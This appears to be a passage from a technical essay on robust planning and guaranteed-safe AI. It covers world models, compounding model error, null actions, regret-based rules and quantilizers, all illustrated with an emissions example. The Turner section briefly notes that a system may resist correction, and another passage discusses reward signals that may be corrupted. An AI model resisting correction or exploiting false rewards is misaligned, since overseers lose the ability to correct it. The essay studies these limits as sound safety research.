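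### Designs that are fragile to unplanned events

Jean Carlson and John Doyle generalized the point in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999). They studied systems optimized for high yield despite known hazards, such as a forest with firebreaks placed according to where sparks usually land. These designs withstand the hazards they were built for but are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unanticipated events.

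Suppose a budget is split between protection against two kinds of fire. Ordinary fires make up 99% of the total and rare ones 1%, and the loss from a fire of either kind is 1 divided by the share of the budget spent on protection against it. The plan with the lowest average loss spends 91% of the budget on ordinary fires and 9% on rare ones. It loses 1.1 on each ordinary fire and 11 on each rare one, for an average of 1.2, compared with 2 for an even split. But if half of all fires turn out to be the rare kind, the optimized plan loses 6.0 on average and the even split still loses 2. A third kind of fire, missing from the model, would get no protection.

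Optimization can still be worthwhile, since the optimized plan loses 40% less than the even split if the probabilities are right. But good performance against listed hazards is poor evidence of good performance against unlisted ones, because the optimizer takes resources away from anything the model treats as unimportant.

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent tried to include misspecification in the optimization itself. In *Robustness* (2008), the decision maker has an approximate model $P_0$, doubts it, and solves

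$$\max_x \min_P\; \mathbb E_P[U(x)] + \theta\, D(P\,\|\,P_0),$$

where $U$ is the payoff, $D$ is relative entropy and $\theta$ is the price of departing from the model. A smaller $\theta$ means more caution. The alternatives can shift the average of the model's random shocks in a way that depends on past events, so they can imitate missing dynamics as well as wrong probabilities. They cannot act on equations that contain no randomness.

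Suppose the approximate model gives the factory's daily emissions an average of $2x$ and a standard deviation of 5. In this framework, the leak shifts the average by $0.004x^2$, which corresponds to a relative entropy of 0.003 per day at an output of 10 and 2 per day at an output of 50.

Hansen and Sargent choose $\theta$ by considering which alternatives would be hard to distinguish from the approximate model with the available data. If the factory guards against shifts that a test on 60 days of data would misjudge 10% of the time, it covers shifts of up to 1.65 units. It then produces 49.2 units and emits 108, because a leak that is hard to detect at low output becomes much larger at high output. Choosing alternatives by how hard they are to detect is sensible if the data come from conditions like those under the plan, but otherwise it can exclude the error that matters.

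### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if built successfully. The table's right-hand column applies each level to the leak.

| Level | World model | What it would take to cover the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | Training data from high output |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Training data from high output |
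| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models that humans have proposed | A model with a leak that has enough weight |
| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | An expert who thinks of leaks |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | A correct physical description of the seal |
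| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in all possible worlds | Nothing further |

A system can mix levels, for instance with a stronger model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

Level 2 can turn a structural error into uncertainty about which model is right. Suppose a planner considers two models equally likely, a constant rate of 2.04 and a "leak model" with a rate of $2 + 0.004x$. After a typical record of 60 low-output days, the leak model has a probability of about 77%. A planner who accepts at most a 5% risk must then meet the constraint under the leak model, which limits output to 45.8. But if the planner never included the leak model, the constant rate keeps a probability of 100%, whatever the data. Dalrymple and colleagues describe Bayesian inference over world models as a theoretical solution to the problem of models that are confidently wrong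 in new situations. This works only if the prior gives some weight to a model close enough to the truth.

The sound abstractions at Level 4 are simplified models that omit detail but keep every possible behavior. Whenever the detailed system can move from one state to another, the simplified model must allow a corresponding move. For the leaking factory, "emissions are between $2x$ and $2x + 0.006x^2$" is a sound abstraction, while "emissions are exactly $2x$" is more precise but unsound because it excludes possible emissions above $2x$.

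A model that is sound relative to physics can still fail if its facts about the starting state are wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a molecule's toxicity to humans, which depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. In the factory, a proof from the laws of fluid flow would have to start from the actual shape and condition of the seal. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore combine physics with inference from data, and they expect the computation to be a major obstacle.

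They doubt that a model of people can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest assigning each person a set of possible behaviors, each of which may be random, and requiring the plan to be safe for every combination. This is a robust constraint with human behavior as the uncertain data. If the set contains everything people could physically do, it requires no assumptions about their psychology, but the plan must then be safe even if the factory's operators sabotage it. A smaller set requires evidence that people will not do what it leaves out.

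### Credal sets and partial knowledge

In the formal version of the framework, a world model assigns each state-action pair a credal set, which is a set of distributions over the next state and observation. Credal sets are ambiguity sets under another name, and because each state-action pair has its own, the model has the same structure as a rectangular robust Markov decision process.

A credal set lets a modeler specify some things precisely and leave others open. Suppose the factory's model assumes only that the rate stays between 2 and 2.3, and allows it to vary within that range for any reason, including a change in output. The true rate, $2 + 0.004x$, stays within the range for every output up to 75, so the model covers it even without a term for a leak.

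Before any data are used, the robust plan is to produce $100/2.3 = 43.5$ units, the same as for an unknown constant rate between 2 and 2.3. A planner who assumes a constant rate then uses the low-output record to narrow the interval to 2.04 ± 0.025 and raises output to 48.4 units. If the rate may vary freely with output, the record does not limit the rate at 43 units, so the plan stays at 43.5 and emits 94.5. Allowing the rate to vary independently across situations made rectangular sets too cautious in some multi-step problems, but here it protects the plan against a mechanism that nobody has modeled.

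Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced in 2020, extends this idea to agents that learn. An ordinary Bayesian agent needs a hypothesis that matches the true environment at least approximately, but the world is too complicated for any agent to describe completely. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some regularities and leave the rest open, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result. The agent then needs only a hypothesis whose regularities hold in the true environment. However, if the rate can exceed 2.3, the factory's credal set is wrong, and the analysis still misses any harmful effect on a variable outside the model.

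### Multiplying a small model error by many steps

An obvious objection to proofs about a model is that the real world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer in part that a proof can account for model error. In their simple example, the specification covers $n$ steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step. If a policy provably meets the specification in the model, it should meet it in the real world with probability at least

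$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 1,000 steps, the guarantee is 37%. A 99% guarantee requires an $\epsilon$ of about one in 100,000 over the same period, and about three in ten billion for a system that acts every second for a year.

These figures are lower bounds, and the true probability of success may be much higher, since many model errors do no harm. The formula holds if the chance of an error at each step is at most $\epsilon$ given that the model has been right so far. If $\epsilon$ is only the overall chance of an error at each step, errors at different steps might all occur in different runs, so the guarantee is only $1 - n\epsilon$, which is zero in the example with 1,000 steps.

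The formula becomes rigorous if, for every state and action, the model's prediction for the next step is within $\epsilon$ of the true distribution in total variation. One can then pair a simulated run with a real one so that, if they have agreed so far, they agree at the next step with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. They therefore agree for all $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$, and when they do, the real run meets the specification if the simulated one does.

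The words "for every state and action" matter because an optimizer decides which states and actions occur, while a test on recorded data usually estimates only an average error. Suppose a policy can choose among 1,000 actions at each step, and the model is wrong about one of them. If the recorded policy picks actions at random, it encounters the error in 0.1% of steps. If the error makes that action look best, an optimizer chooses it at every step, and the guarantee falls to zero. Even if the optimized policy encounters the error only five times as often as the recorded policy, the guarantee over 1,000 steps falls from 37% to 0.7%.

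Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest verifying a system for a limited period and requiring a new verification before it continues. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, a period of ten steps has a 99% guarantee. Over a hundred such periods in a row, the guarantee falls to 37%, so shorter periods help only if someone detects an error and corrects the model before the error does harm.

### The dispute over accuracy

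Critics argue that the framework leaves the hardest part undone. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, says that "you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world. He would rather study the threats directly.

Andrew Dickson makes a similar case in an essay that Nora Ammann, an author of the framework, quotes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had proved that its onboard software was free of certain failures, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. He also argues that a proof about the physical world needs detailed data about its initial state, which are often unavailable.

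Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if the model cannot predict the temperature, and it may not require complete data about the starting state. The upper bound on the factory's leak relies on the same reasoning. This reasoning is a good answer to the complaint that all models are approximate, but it doesn't show how to know that the bound is high enough.

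To guarantee that a virus cannot infect a human, Ammann proposes checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. This avoids simulating a whole body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies. The guarantee depends on having a complete list of surface proteins, a sound model of how each pair interacts, and no other way into the cell. An omission from any of these is a structural error that more precise calculations would not reveal. The guarantee also covers only infection, so a sequence that codes for a toxin could pass.

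Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the framework, replies that engineers can choose to build systems that are easy to verify. Hatfield-Dodds objects that proving synthetic DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answers that the proof would only need to show that a synthesis machine makes nothing outside a list of approved sequences, which a biosafety board could draw up. Such a proof is much more plausible. Hatfield-Dodds is right that this moves the problem, because the board must now make the biological judgment, but the board can examine each sequence before anyone makes it.

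Some of the disagreement is about what the framework promises. Dickson takes its advocates to promise failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe objects that the specification may allow some probability of harm. Allowing this lowers the standard of proof, but a claim that the risk is below 1% still depends on the model, and a structural error in the model can make that claim as wrong as a claim of zero risk.

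Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model makes them explicit. The factory example partly supports this. An engineer who reads "emissions equal 2.04 times output" may ask whether the rate stays constant, whereas a neural network trained on the same record could contain the same assumption without anyone seeing it. But auditors find questionable statements more easily than missing ones, and nothing in the equation represents a contaminated well.

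They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because such a system needs accurate predictions only for the plan it has chosen, and it can correct its course along the way. A verifier needs a bound that people can check and that holds for every plan the optimizer might propose, so such a system could exist even if no such bound did.

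If a model is wrong, Ammann and Dalrymple and colleagues would rely on a monitor that compares observations with predictions and hands control to a backup system when the two don't match. At the plan of 48.4 units, with the measurement errors assumed earlier, a monitor would usually detect the factory's leak within a week, but the factory would have broken the limit every day until then. That may be tolerable for emissions, but not if the first violation is irreversible.

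The two sides are closer on scope than their titles suggest. Ammann considers the approach best suited to fields with solid scientific knowledge and no chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains. He considers it unsuitable for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular people do. Power grid engineers can often use measurements and physical law to justify a bound on what their model omits. Dickson's objection is strongest where nobody can yet justify such a bound, and he expects this to be true of most of the gravest AI threats.

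## When the robust answer is to do nothing

A larger uncertainty set covers more possible model errors but leaves fewer acceptable plans. Raising the bound on the factory's leak from $0.006x^2$ to $0.6x^2$ lowers the factory's output from 44.2 units to 11.4. If the set keeps growing, the best remaining plan may be the null action: doing nothing or switching off. In other problems, no plan passes, or a plan passes with a guarantee that is true but worthless. These failures have different causes and need different fixes.

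### A worst case that rewards inaction

Suppose the factory can produce up to 50 units within its emissions limit, and its profit per unit may be anywhere from −0.2 to 2. The worst-case profit from $x$ units is $-0.2x$, so the robust optimum is to produce nothing. Full production could earn up to 100 or lose up to 10, but the possible gain doesn't affect the plan because the objective includes only the worst-case profit.

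The robust plan depends on the sign of the lowest possible profit per unit. If that profit were 0.01, the plan would jump from producing nothing to producing all 50 units, much as the robust portfolio jumped to a single stock.

Planning against a set of distributions can give a less drastic answer. Suppose the model predicts a profit of 0.9 per unit, and the planner considers every distribution within a total variation distance $e$ of the model's. The worst distribution assigns probability $e$ to the lowest profit, so the expected profit per unit is $0.9 - 1.1e$. The factory runs at full capacity unless $e$ exceeds 0.82.

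Shutting down is the robust choice here partly because it costs nothing. If customers charged a penalty of 15 unless the factory delivered all 50 units, the factory would lose 15 by shutting down and at most 10 by running at full production, so the robust plan would be to produce.

### No action passes

Now suppose the planner limits the probability of harm. Let $q(a)$ be the world model's probability of harm after action $a$, and suppose the true distribution of outcomes may be anywhere within total variation $e$ of the model's. The worst-case probability of harm is

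$$\min\{q(a) + e,\; 1\}.$$

A model error of $e$ can raise the probability of harm by at most $e$, which happens when that much probability moves from harmless outcomes to a harmful one. If the tolerated risk is $\delta$, an action $a$ passes only if its modeled probability of harm $q(a)$ satisfies $q(a) \le \delta - e$. When $\delta$ is smaller than $e$, no action passes, including the null action. With a model error of 1% and a tolerated risk of 0.1%, even an action that never causes harm in the model has a worst-case risk of 1%, ten times the limit.

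Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose that AI systems estimate the risk that a plan violates someone's rights and block plans above a threshold. They want the threshold to be extremely low but not zero, "to avoid paralysis", since almost every action carries some risk. The calculation shows that the threshold must also exceed the model error. Bajgar and Horenovsky cite about 1.3 deaths per 10,000 road vehicles per year in the United States as an imperfect guide to the risk that society accepts. A plan for a year of driving could meet that standard against a total variation ball only if the model's error over the whole year were below about 1 in 7,400.

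Using the same $e$ for every action also gives no advantage to actions that people understand well, because it lowers the tolerated risk from $\delta$ to $\delta - e$ for all of them. If the planner replaced the limit with a penalty $C$ for harm, and no probability reached 1, the worst-case expected penalty would rise by $eC$ for every action and their ranking would stay the same.

A Wasserstein ball does distinguish between actions. If all of an action's modeled outcomes are at least a distance $D$ from any harmful one, the probability of harm is at most $0.01/D$ under every distribution in a type-1 ball of radius 0.01. With a tolerated risk of 0.1%, the action passes if $D$ is at least 10. This helps only if the chosen distance measure reflects how hard it is for a safe outcome to become harmful.

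### True guarantees that are worthless

Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, call a prediction "wild" if its error is usually small but the provable bound on that error is far larger, and they consider such predictions common in modern machine learning. Suppose a neural network predicts an emission rate of 2 and is usually within 0.05 of the truth, but the best proven bound on its error is 40. A robust plan must then allow for a rate of 42, so the factory can produce only 2.4 units. If it produced 50 anyway, the bound would guarantee only that emissions would not exceed 2,100.

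A small set can have the same effect if harm grows fast enough. Kurtz and van Parys consider a company choosing a hub for customers whose frustration grows with the square of their distance from it. The company knows only that the customers are in a region of radius $R$ and that their distribution lies in a Wasserstein ball of radius $r$. Moving a share $r/R$ of the customers by a distance $R$ is an average move of $r$, the most the ball allows, and can add roughly $rR$ to the average squared distance. They prove that when $r \le 2R$, no hub can guarantee an average squared distance below $rR/2$. If customers can move only 1 km on average, this bound is 50 km² in a region of radius 100 km and 5,000 km² in one of radius 10,000 km. If the ball is large enough to contain every distribution on the region, the robust hub is at the region's center, wherever the data place the customers.

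The solver reports an error if no action passes, and a plan with zero output is also easy to notice. A vacuous guarantee is easier to miss because the solver still returns a plan with a valid certificate. One way to catch it is to compare the guarantee with what people know without it. If the factory's machines can't physically emit more than 500 units, a proven limit of 2,100 adds no information.

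### When switching off is unsafe

A common workaround is to exempt the null action, so that the system stops whenever no other action passes. For the limit on harm, this means assuming that the null action's true risk is at most $\delta$, however wrong the rest of the model is. This assumption is empirical and needs evidence.

In the factory's simple model, the claim holds because any emission rate times zero output is zero. But a tank of chemicals could still leak while the factory is closed. A new system often has a long record of what happens without it, but a system that already controls something may have almost none, because nearly all its data come from times when it was running.

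The exemption can fail badly for a system that runs a nuclear reactor's cooling pumps, because doing nothing is one of the most dangerous actions it can take. Just after shutdown, a reactor still produces about 6% of its full-power heat, so it needs cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but three melted down after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling.

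Bajgar and Horenovsky allow inaction as a default only "in cases where this is safe". Otherwise, an uncertain system should choose an alternative that is clearly permissible or ask a human. Asking works only if the system can wait safely for the answer.

For a system already in control, the default can be to continue the current policy. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, took this approach in simulations of insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, where stopping insulin would be deadly. Their algorithm looks for a better treatment policy but must, with high probability, avoid choosing one that makes dangerously low blood sugar more common than it is under the current policy. In 200 trials it never chose such a policy, and it needed only three to six months of data to make safe improvements. A standard algorithm often proposed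 policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar.

Such a requirement always has a feasible answer, because the existing policy is never worse than itself. But it only guarantees a policy no worse than the existing one, so keeping a dangerous policy satisfies it. Data about the existing policy's past effects may also be misleading if the patient's condition changes.

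### Turner's no-free-lunch theorem

Even a perfect model of the world doesn't help if the objective is too uncertain. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves a limit on robust optimization in this case. He measures a policy $\pi$ by its proportional regret, the share of the attainable value that it loses:

$$\rho(\pi,R) = \frac{V_R^{\max} - V_R(\pi)}{V_R^{\max} - V_R^{\min}}.$$

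Here $V_R(\pi)$ is the policy's value under objective $R$, and the other two values are the highest and lowest that any policy achieves. The theorem has four premises:

1. The planner judges a policy by its highest proportional regret over a set of possible objectives.
2. The set contains some objective $R$ and a reversed version of it, $-mR+b$ with $m>0$.
3. Policies differ in value under $R$.
4. The policy can't depend on which objective is true.

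Every policy has a worst-case proportional regret of at least 1/2. Rescaling an objective or adding a constant doesn't change proportional regret, so we can treat the reversed objective as $-R$. Reversal swaps the best and worst policies, which gives $\rho(\pi,-R) = 1-\rho(\pi,R)$. A policy's regrets under $R$ and $-R$ therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

The factory with uncertain profit meets these premises, because $-0.2x$ is $2x$ multiplied by −0.1. Producing $x$ units has a proportional regret of $1-x/50$ if the profit is 2 per unit and $x/50$ if it is −0.2. The best compromise is 25 units, with a regret of 1/2 in both cases. The theorem therefore doesn't support the null action, which has a regret of 1 if the profit is 2. Proportional regret gives a loss of 10 the same weight as a missed profit of 100, because it scales each objective to its own range.

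The second premise is the easiest one for a real uncertainty set to violate. If one policy scores strictly higher than another under every objective in the set, the set can't contain a reversed pair. In the original emissions problem, for example, only the rates are uncertain, and more output is always better. Turner shows that the second premise holds if the set contains every reward function with values in some interval. Such a set represents almost complete ignorance about what people want.

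The proof fails without that premise, but the problem may remain. Suppose exactly one of three possible outcomes is valuable, but nobody knows which. None of the three possible objectives is the reverse of another, yet the best policy gives each outcome a probability of 1/3 and has a regret of 2/3, which is worse than Turner's bound. The objectives in a useful set must agree enough for some policy to do reasonably well under all of them.

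*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel (2017)* proves a similar result for a system that observes rewards that may be false. If the rewards can be corrupted in any way, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. For example, a robot that earns suspiciously high rewards in the shower might bake cakes instead, but the cake rewards could equally be the false ones.

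The fourth premise fails if the system can learn or if someone can correct it. Turner supposes that a supervisor replaces the policy with the best one for the true objective after $t$ steps, and that the system can always return to its starting state within $k$ steps. Worst-case proportional regret is then at most $1-\gamma^{t+k}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 14% if correction and return take 15 steps in total, and 65% if they take 105. Turner calls the assumption of perfect correction optimistic, since a system may resist correction. Correction can't undo an irreversible first move, so waiting for it helps only if the important options remain available.

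### Robots that freeze in crowds

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem. When a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planning algorithm classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary maneuvers.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds (2018)* says that a robot can freeze when overly cautious predictions of where each person might walk combine to block every path. But Trautman and Krause found that the uncertainty of the predictions has little to do with the problem. Suppose, for example, that people stand in a row with their centers 1 meter apart. Each person is half a meter wide, and the robot is 0.6 meters wide. An uncertainty of 0.25 meters in each person's position closes the gaps, but even with perfect predictions the gaps are only half a meter, which is too narrow.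 The robot can pass only if two neighbors each move 5 centimeters aside, and this cannot happen in a model where people ignore the robot.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues therefore modeled the paths of the robot and the people jointly in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013). Their model gives a lower probability to combinations in which two paths come too close. The robot computes the most probable combination and takes the next step of its own path in that combination. To test the method, they collected 488 runs over about three months in a university cafeteria, where a robot had to travel 6 meters through lunchtime crowds.

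With the most developed version of the cooperative model, the robot performed about as well as it did under human remote control at densities near one person per square meter. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A reactive planner based on the widely used dynamic window approach failed above 0.55 people per square meter. Ignoring cooperation therefore made the robot both less safe and less useful.

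The drawback is that safety now depends on people making room. At first the robot was nearly invisible to cafeteria patrons in denser crowds, so the researchers gave it a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. An operator stayed within a few meters for emergency stops, and Trautman and colleagues think their presence probably affected the results. The experiment shows that cooperation helps in a cafeteria, but it doesn't guarantee safety around a person who is looking at a phone or deliberately blocks the way.

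*Frozone (2020)* instead identifies areas where the robot might freeze and steers around them. The robot froze less often than with existing methods, but according to the paper, it can't avoid freezing altogether without human cooperation.

### Cars and reasonably foreseeable behavior

Self-driving cars face the same difficulty at higher speeds. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They point out that a car surrounded by others on a highway can't prevent all of them from hitting it. A rule against ever being in that position would prevent the car from driving at all.

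Their model limits the worst case to what road users can reasonably be expected to do. Take two cars in one lane. The rear car travels at speed $v_r$, may accelerate at up to $\alpha$ during a response time $\rho$, and then brakes at a rate of at least $\beta_{\min}$. The front car travels at speed $v_f$ and brakes at a rate of at most $\beta_{\max}$. The required distance is

$$v_r\rho + \tfrac12\alpha\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\alpha\rho)^2}{2\beta_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\beta_{\max}},$$

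or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the rear car's stopping distance in the worst case, and the last is the shortest distance in which the front car can stop.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 meters per second, with $\rho=0.5$ seconds and $\alpha$, $\beta_{\min}$ and $\beta_{\max}$ equal to 2, 4 and 8 meters per second squared. The required distance is 79 meters. If the front car might stop instantly, the last term would disappear and the distance would be 135 meters. With cars 5 meters long, a lane can carry about 1,280 cars per hour at the smaller distance and about 770 at the larger.

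If the front car hits a stationary truck and stops dead, the rear car could hit the front car at up to 21 meters per second, even though it kept the smaller distance that the rules require. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety guarantees only that the car won't cause a collision, and that no collisions will occur if everyone follows the rules and stays within the assumed limits.

Someone still has to choose those limits. IEEE 2846, a 2022 technical standard, lists the kinds of assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behavior that such models should include, but it does not set numerical values. If drivers often exceed a chosen limit, the guarantee is still true but of little use to passengers.

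### How often robust plans are this cautious

Robust optimization needs an uncertainty set, and conformal prediction can calibrate one even when the user doesn't know the distribution that the data came from. Thomas and colleagues object that building robust constraints into a problem requires knowing this distribution, which users often don't, but that is too strong as a general objection. The planner does need a good reason to believe that a small set contains the truth. In the failures above, the planner either lacks such a reason or faces harm that grows quickly even within a small set.

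Bertsimas and colleagues respond to the charge of excessive caution by arguing that robust solutions "need not be overly conservative" and often resemble those of stochastic methods. In their portfolio experiment, the robust method that looked most cautious on the original data was also the least sensitive to errors. Its results barely changed when they perturbed the returns by up to 5%, whereas perturbations of up to 1% raised the exact portfolios' probability of loss by as much as five or six percentage points.

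The investor in that experiment had a long record from which to build the sets, and could always hold cash with a known return, so some portfolio was feasible however large the set. A mild price of robustness in portfolio problems is therefore weak evidence that a robust plan will be useful in a problem without a relevant record or a null action as predictable as cash.

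## Ways to keep a robust plan useful

In the factory with uncertain profit, planning for the worst case meant giving up a possible gain of 100 to avoid a possible loss of 10. Planners can be less cautious than this without returning to the nominal plan, but every known method either needs an extra assumption or gives a weaker guarantee.

### Judging a plan by its regret

Savage proposed in 1951 to judge a plan by its regret, the gap between its result and the best result possible in hindsight. Under minimax regret, the planner chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

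Suppose again that the profit per unit lies between −0.2 and 2 and that output $x$ can be at most 50. If the profit per unit is 2, the best plan earns 100, so the regret is $100-2x$. If it is −0.2, the best plan is to shut down, and the regret is $0.2x$. The largest regret for any output always occurs at one of these two ends. It is smallest when $100-2x = 0.2x$, which gives an output of about 45.5 and a regret of about 9.1. The worst-case rule gives an output of 0 and a largest regret of 100.

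Ordinary regret, like the worst-case rule, requires the right range of profits, but it doesn't guarantee that the planner won't lose money. It leads to higher output than the 25 units under Turner's proportional regret because it measures losses and missed profits in money.

Minimizing the maximum regret can also produce a riskier plan than the nominal one. Suppose the model predicts a loss of 0.05 per unit, with the same range of possible profits. The nominal plan is to shut down, but the minimax-regret plan still produces 45.5 units, which loses 2.3 if the prediction is right and 9.1 in the worst case. Kurtz and van Parys found the same effect in an example of their hub problem, where the hub with the smallest maximum regret had a higher worst-case cost than the nominal hub for every size of the Wasserstein ball. This happens because regret counts missed gains in the best scenarios as heavily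 as losses in the worst ones. Minimax regret is also hard to compute, even when the nominal problem is a linear program.

### Regret across all error sizes

Kurtz and van Parys propose a different comparison, which they call globalized adversarial regret optimization, or GARO. It is meant for predictions that are usually good but have no useful error bound. Let $\mathcal U_\gamma$ contain all data within a distance $\gamma$ of the prediction, and let $f(x,u)$ be the cost of plan $x$. The adversarial regret is

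$$A(x,\gamma) = \max_{u\in\mathcal U_\gamma} f(x,u) \;-\; \min_{x'}\max_{u\in\mathcal U_\gamma} f(x',u).$$

This compares the plan's worst cost with the worst cost of the best robust plan for the same error size. A plan gets no blame for missing gains that would have required luck. GARO then chooses the plan with the smallest $\alpha$ for which

$$A(x,\gamma) \le \alpha\,\phi(\gamma) \quad\text{for every error size } \gamma \text{ considered.}$$

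The planner chooses the function $\phi$, which determines how much the permitted gap grows with the error. If the actual error is $\gamma^*$, the plan's objective value is at most $\alpha\,\phi(\gamma^*)$ worse than the best robust guarantee for that error size. The planner doesn't need to know $\gamma^*$ or how likely it is.

Suppose the model predicts a profit of 0.9 per unit and can be wrong by up to 1.1. If the prediction is exact, the best plan earns 45, and producing $x$ units earns $0.9(50-x)$ less. If the error can reach 1.1, the best robust plan produces nothing, and producing $x$ units can lose $0.2x$. With $\phi = 1$, GARO makes these two gaps equal by producing 40.9 units. For any error size up to 1.1, its worst-case profit is then at most 8.2 below that of the best robust plan for that size.

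| Rule | Output | Profit if −0.2 per unit | Profit if 0.9 per unit | Profit if 2 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional regret | 25 | −5.0 | 22.5 | 50.0 |
| GARO, $\phi = 1$ | 40.9 | −8.2 | 36.8 | 81.8 |
| Minimax regret | 45.5 | −9.1 | 40.9 | 90.9 |
| Nominal | 50 | −10.0 | 45.0 | 100.0 |

With a predicted loss of 0.05 per unit, shutting down is the best robust plan at every error size, so GARO also selects a shutdown. GARO keeps a plan useful only if the prediction itself favors acting. Its $\alpha$ can also be large, which means that no single plan does well at every error size.

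A related method, robust satisficing, starts from a target and picks the plan whose shortfall grows most slowly as the error grows. For a target profit of 36, this gives an output of 40. Kurtz and van Parys prove that, under standard convexity conditions, at least one satisficing plan is also an ordinary robust plan for a particular size of uncertainty set, so choosing a target is an indirect way of choosing that size. In this example, the size is an error of 0.9, at which the worst-case profit per unit is zero and every output is equally good in the worst case.

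The experiments tested GARO on the problem of buying enough of 50 goods at the lowest cost when prices are uncertain. They combined five versions of the problem with five artificial data sets of 5,000 price records for each type of price distribution, with a fifth of the records kept for testing. The ordinary robust plans with the best balance of average and worst cost used ellipsoids so small that they contained none of the training or test data. In 50 dimensions, a typical draw from a normal distribution is about seven standard deviations from the mean, so an ellipsoid can be large enough to improve the plan but far too small for its guarantee to cover any prices that actually occur.

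With normally distributed prices and $\phi(\gamma) = (1+\gamma)^q$ for $q \ge 0.5$, GARO struck a better balance than the other methods, although satisficing came close. Its guarantees were also tighter over almost the whole range of the test data. With heavy-tailed prices, the settings with $q \ge 1$ had low average costs but higher worst costs than most alternatives. These results come from one kind of problem with artificial data, so they give little indication of how large $\alpha$ would be in a real application.

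GARO covers uncertainty only in the objective, and Kurtz and van Parys leave uncertain constraints to future work. Regret is also a poor standard for a safety limit. If every available plan would exceed the emissions limit by at least 50 units, a plan that exceeds it by exactly 50 has zero regret, but the excess emissions do just as much harm. The planner can keep the limit as a robust constraint and use regret to choose among the plans that satisfy it. If the emissions box limits output to 45.5 units, minimax regret over profits gives an output of 41.3 units.

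### Staying close to trusted behavior

Sometimes the planner can't list the possible harms but knows of a way of acting that is safe on average, such as the choices of experienced operators. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) starts from the distribution of actions that this trusted behavior produces. A quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top share of that distribution. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) summarizes the method.

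This rule is the solution of a robust optimization problem. Let $b(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution, and $\pi(a)$ its probability under the new policy. Each action has an unknown cost $c(a) \ge 0$ that the utility function omits. The planner assumes only that the average cost of trusted behavior is at most 1, and wants the policy's average cost to be at most $t$:

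$$\sum_a \pi(a)c(a) \le t \quad\text{for every } c \ge 0 \text{ with } \sum_a b(a)c(a) \le 1.$$

The worst case puts all the cost on one action. That action can then cost $1/b(a)$, which adds $\pi(a)/b(a)$ to the policy's average. The robust constraint therefore requires

$$\pi(a) \le t\,b(a) \quad\text{for every action } a.$$

This condition is also sufficient, because multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and summing over $a$ gives an average of at most $t$. Actions that never occur in trusted behavior get probability zero.

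To maximize expected utility under this constraint, the planner gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1. With $t = 10$, this covers exactly the best tenth of the trusted distribution. CVaR is calculated the same way, except that an adversary shifts probability to the worst outcomes under the same kind of cap.

Suppose that once in 1,000 decisions, experienced managers choose a plan that ruins the machinery, and that the profit estimate omits the damage. If this plan looks the most profitable, a maximizer always chooses it, while a quantilizer with $t=10$ chooses it 1% of the time. The quantilizer also chooses a brilliant plan at most 1% of the time if managers would think of it only once in 1,000 decisions.

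A simple alternative is to draw ten plans from the trusted distribution and carry out the one with the highest estimated utility. This also raises no plan's probability more than tenfold, since each draw adds at most $b(a)$. On average, the chosen plan ranks around the 91st percentile of trusted behavior, compared with the 95th for the quantilizer. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Drawing ten plans is practical, so the main difficulty is finding a trustworthy distribution.

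In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Ryan Carey argues that a teacher writing a reward function may forget some failures, but ought not to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. He adds that good performance can't be assured without such an assumption. The assumption can fail if people copy one another's mistakes, or if an action is harmless when a person takes it but harmful when a machine takes it thousands of times.

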